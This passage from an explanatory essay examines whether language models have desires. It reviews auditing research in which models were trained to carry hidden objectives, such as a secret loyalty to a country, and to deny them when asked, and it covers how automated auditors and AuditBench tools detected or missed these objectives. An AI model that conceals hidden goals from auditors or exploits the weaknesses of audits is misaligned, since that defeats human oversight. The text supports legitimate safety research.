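The evidence about desire is much thinner. Samuel Marks and colleagues established the approach used in this work in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025). As Slocum and colleagues describe it, they combined synthetic documents with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, to give models unusual tendencies that the models wouldn't mention. Teams of auditors then tried to work out what was wrong with the models. Later that year, Marks, Bricken and colleagues reported in "Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents" that automated auditors had also uncovered a model's hidden goal.

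*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't confess to it when asked directly. The researchers also built an automated investigator and gave it different sets of tools. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, so the way researchers plant a tendency affects how well a detection method appears to work.

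The most effective tools in *AuditBench* used a second model to write many different prompts for the model under investigation, and needed no access to its internals. Tools that examined the model's internals helped mainly with the easier cases. This result is disappointing for internal evidence, but part of the problem was how the investigator used the tools. Some produced accurate evidence on their own but did little to improve the investigator's conclusions, because it neglected them, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis. Interventions may also be better suited to testing a specific hypothesis about a tendency than to searching for an unknown one.

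Even a successful audit may find a habit rather than a desire. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining the same way at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, a model with a planted loyalty might only have learned to say flattering things whenever a certain country comes up.

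Goals are also harder to infer from behaviour in language models than in animals. Smith and colleagues observe that we can safely assume most animals want to eat and to escape danger, so we can infer something about their beliefs from their actions. With a language model, we are usually unsure of both its beliefs and its desires.

Friedman and Duede found few attempts to identify desires inside language models. One account they discuss says that a system desires something if it has enough of these typical features: acting in ways it believes will bring the thing about, taking pleasure in seeming to get it, and noticing information that bears on it. Researchers can test a language model for the first and last, but they have no agreed test for pleasure.

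Planting a claim and a goal in the same model would give a more direct test of desire. Suppose researchers trained a model to be secretly loyal to one country, then trained it to believe the false claim that readers distrust any country it praises. If the model wanted to help the country, it should stop praising it and might even start criticising it, but if it only had a habit of praise, it would carry on. The model would also keep praising the country if it wanted to help but didn't believe the claim, so the researchers would first need to show that it used the claim in other decisions.
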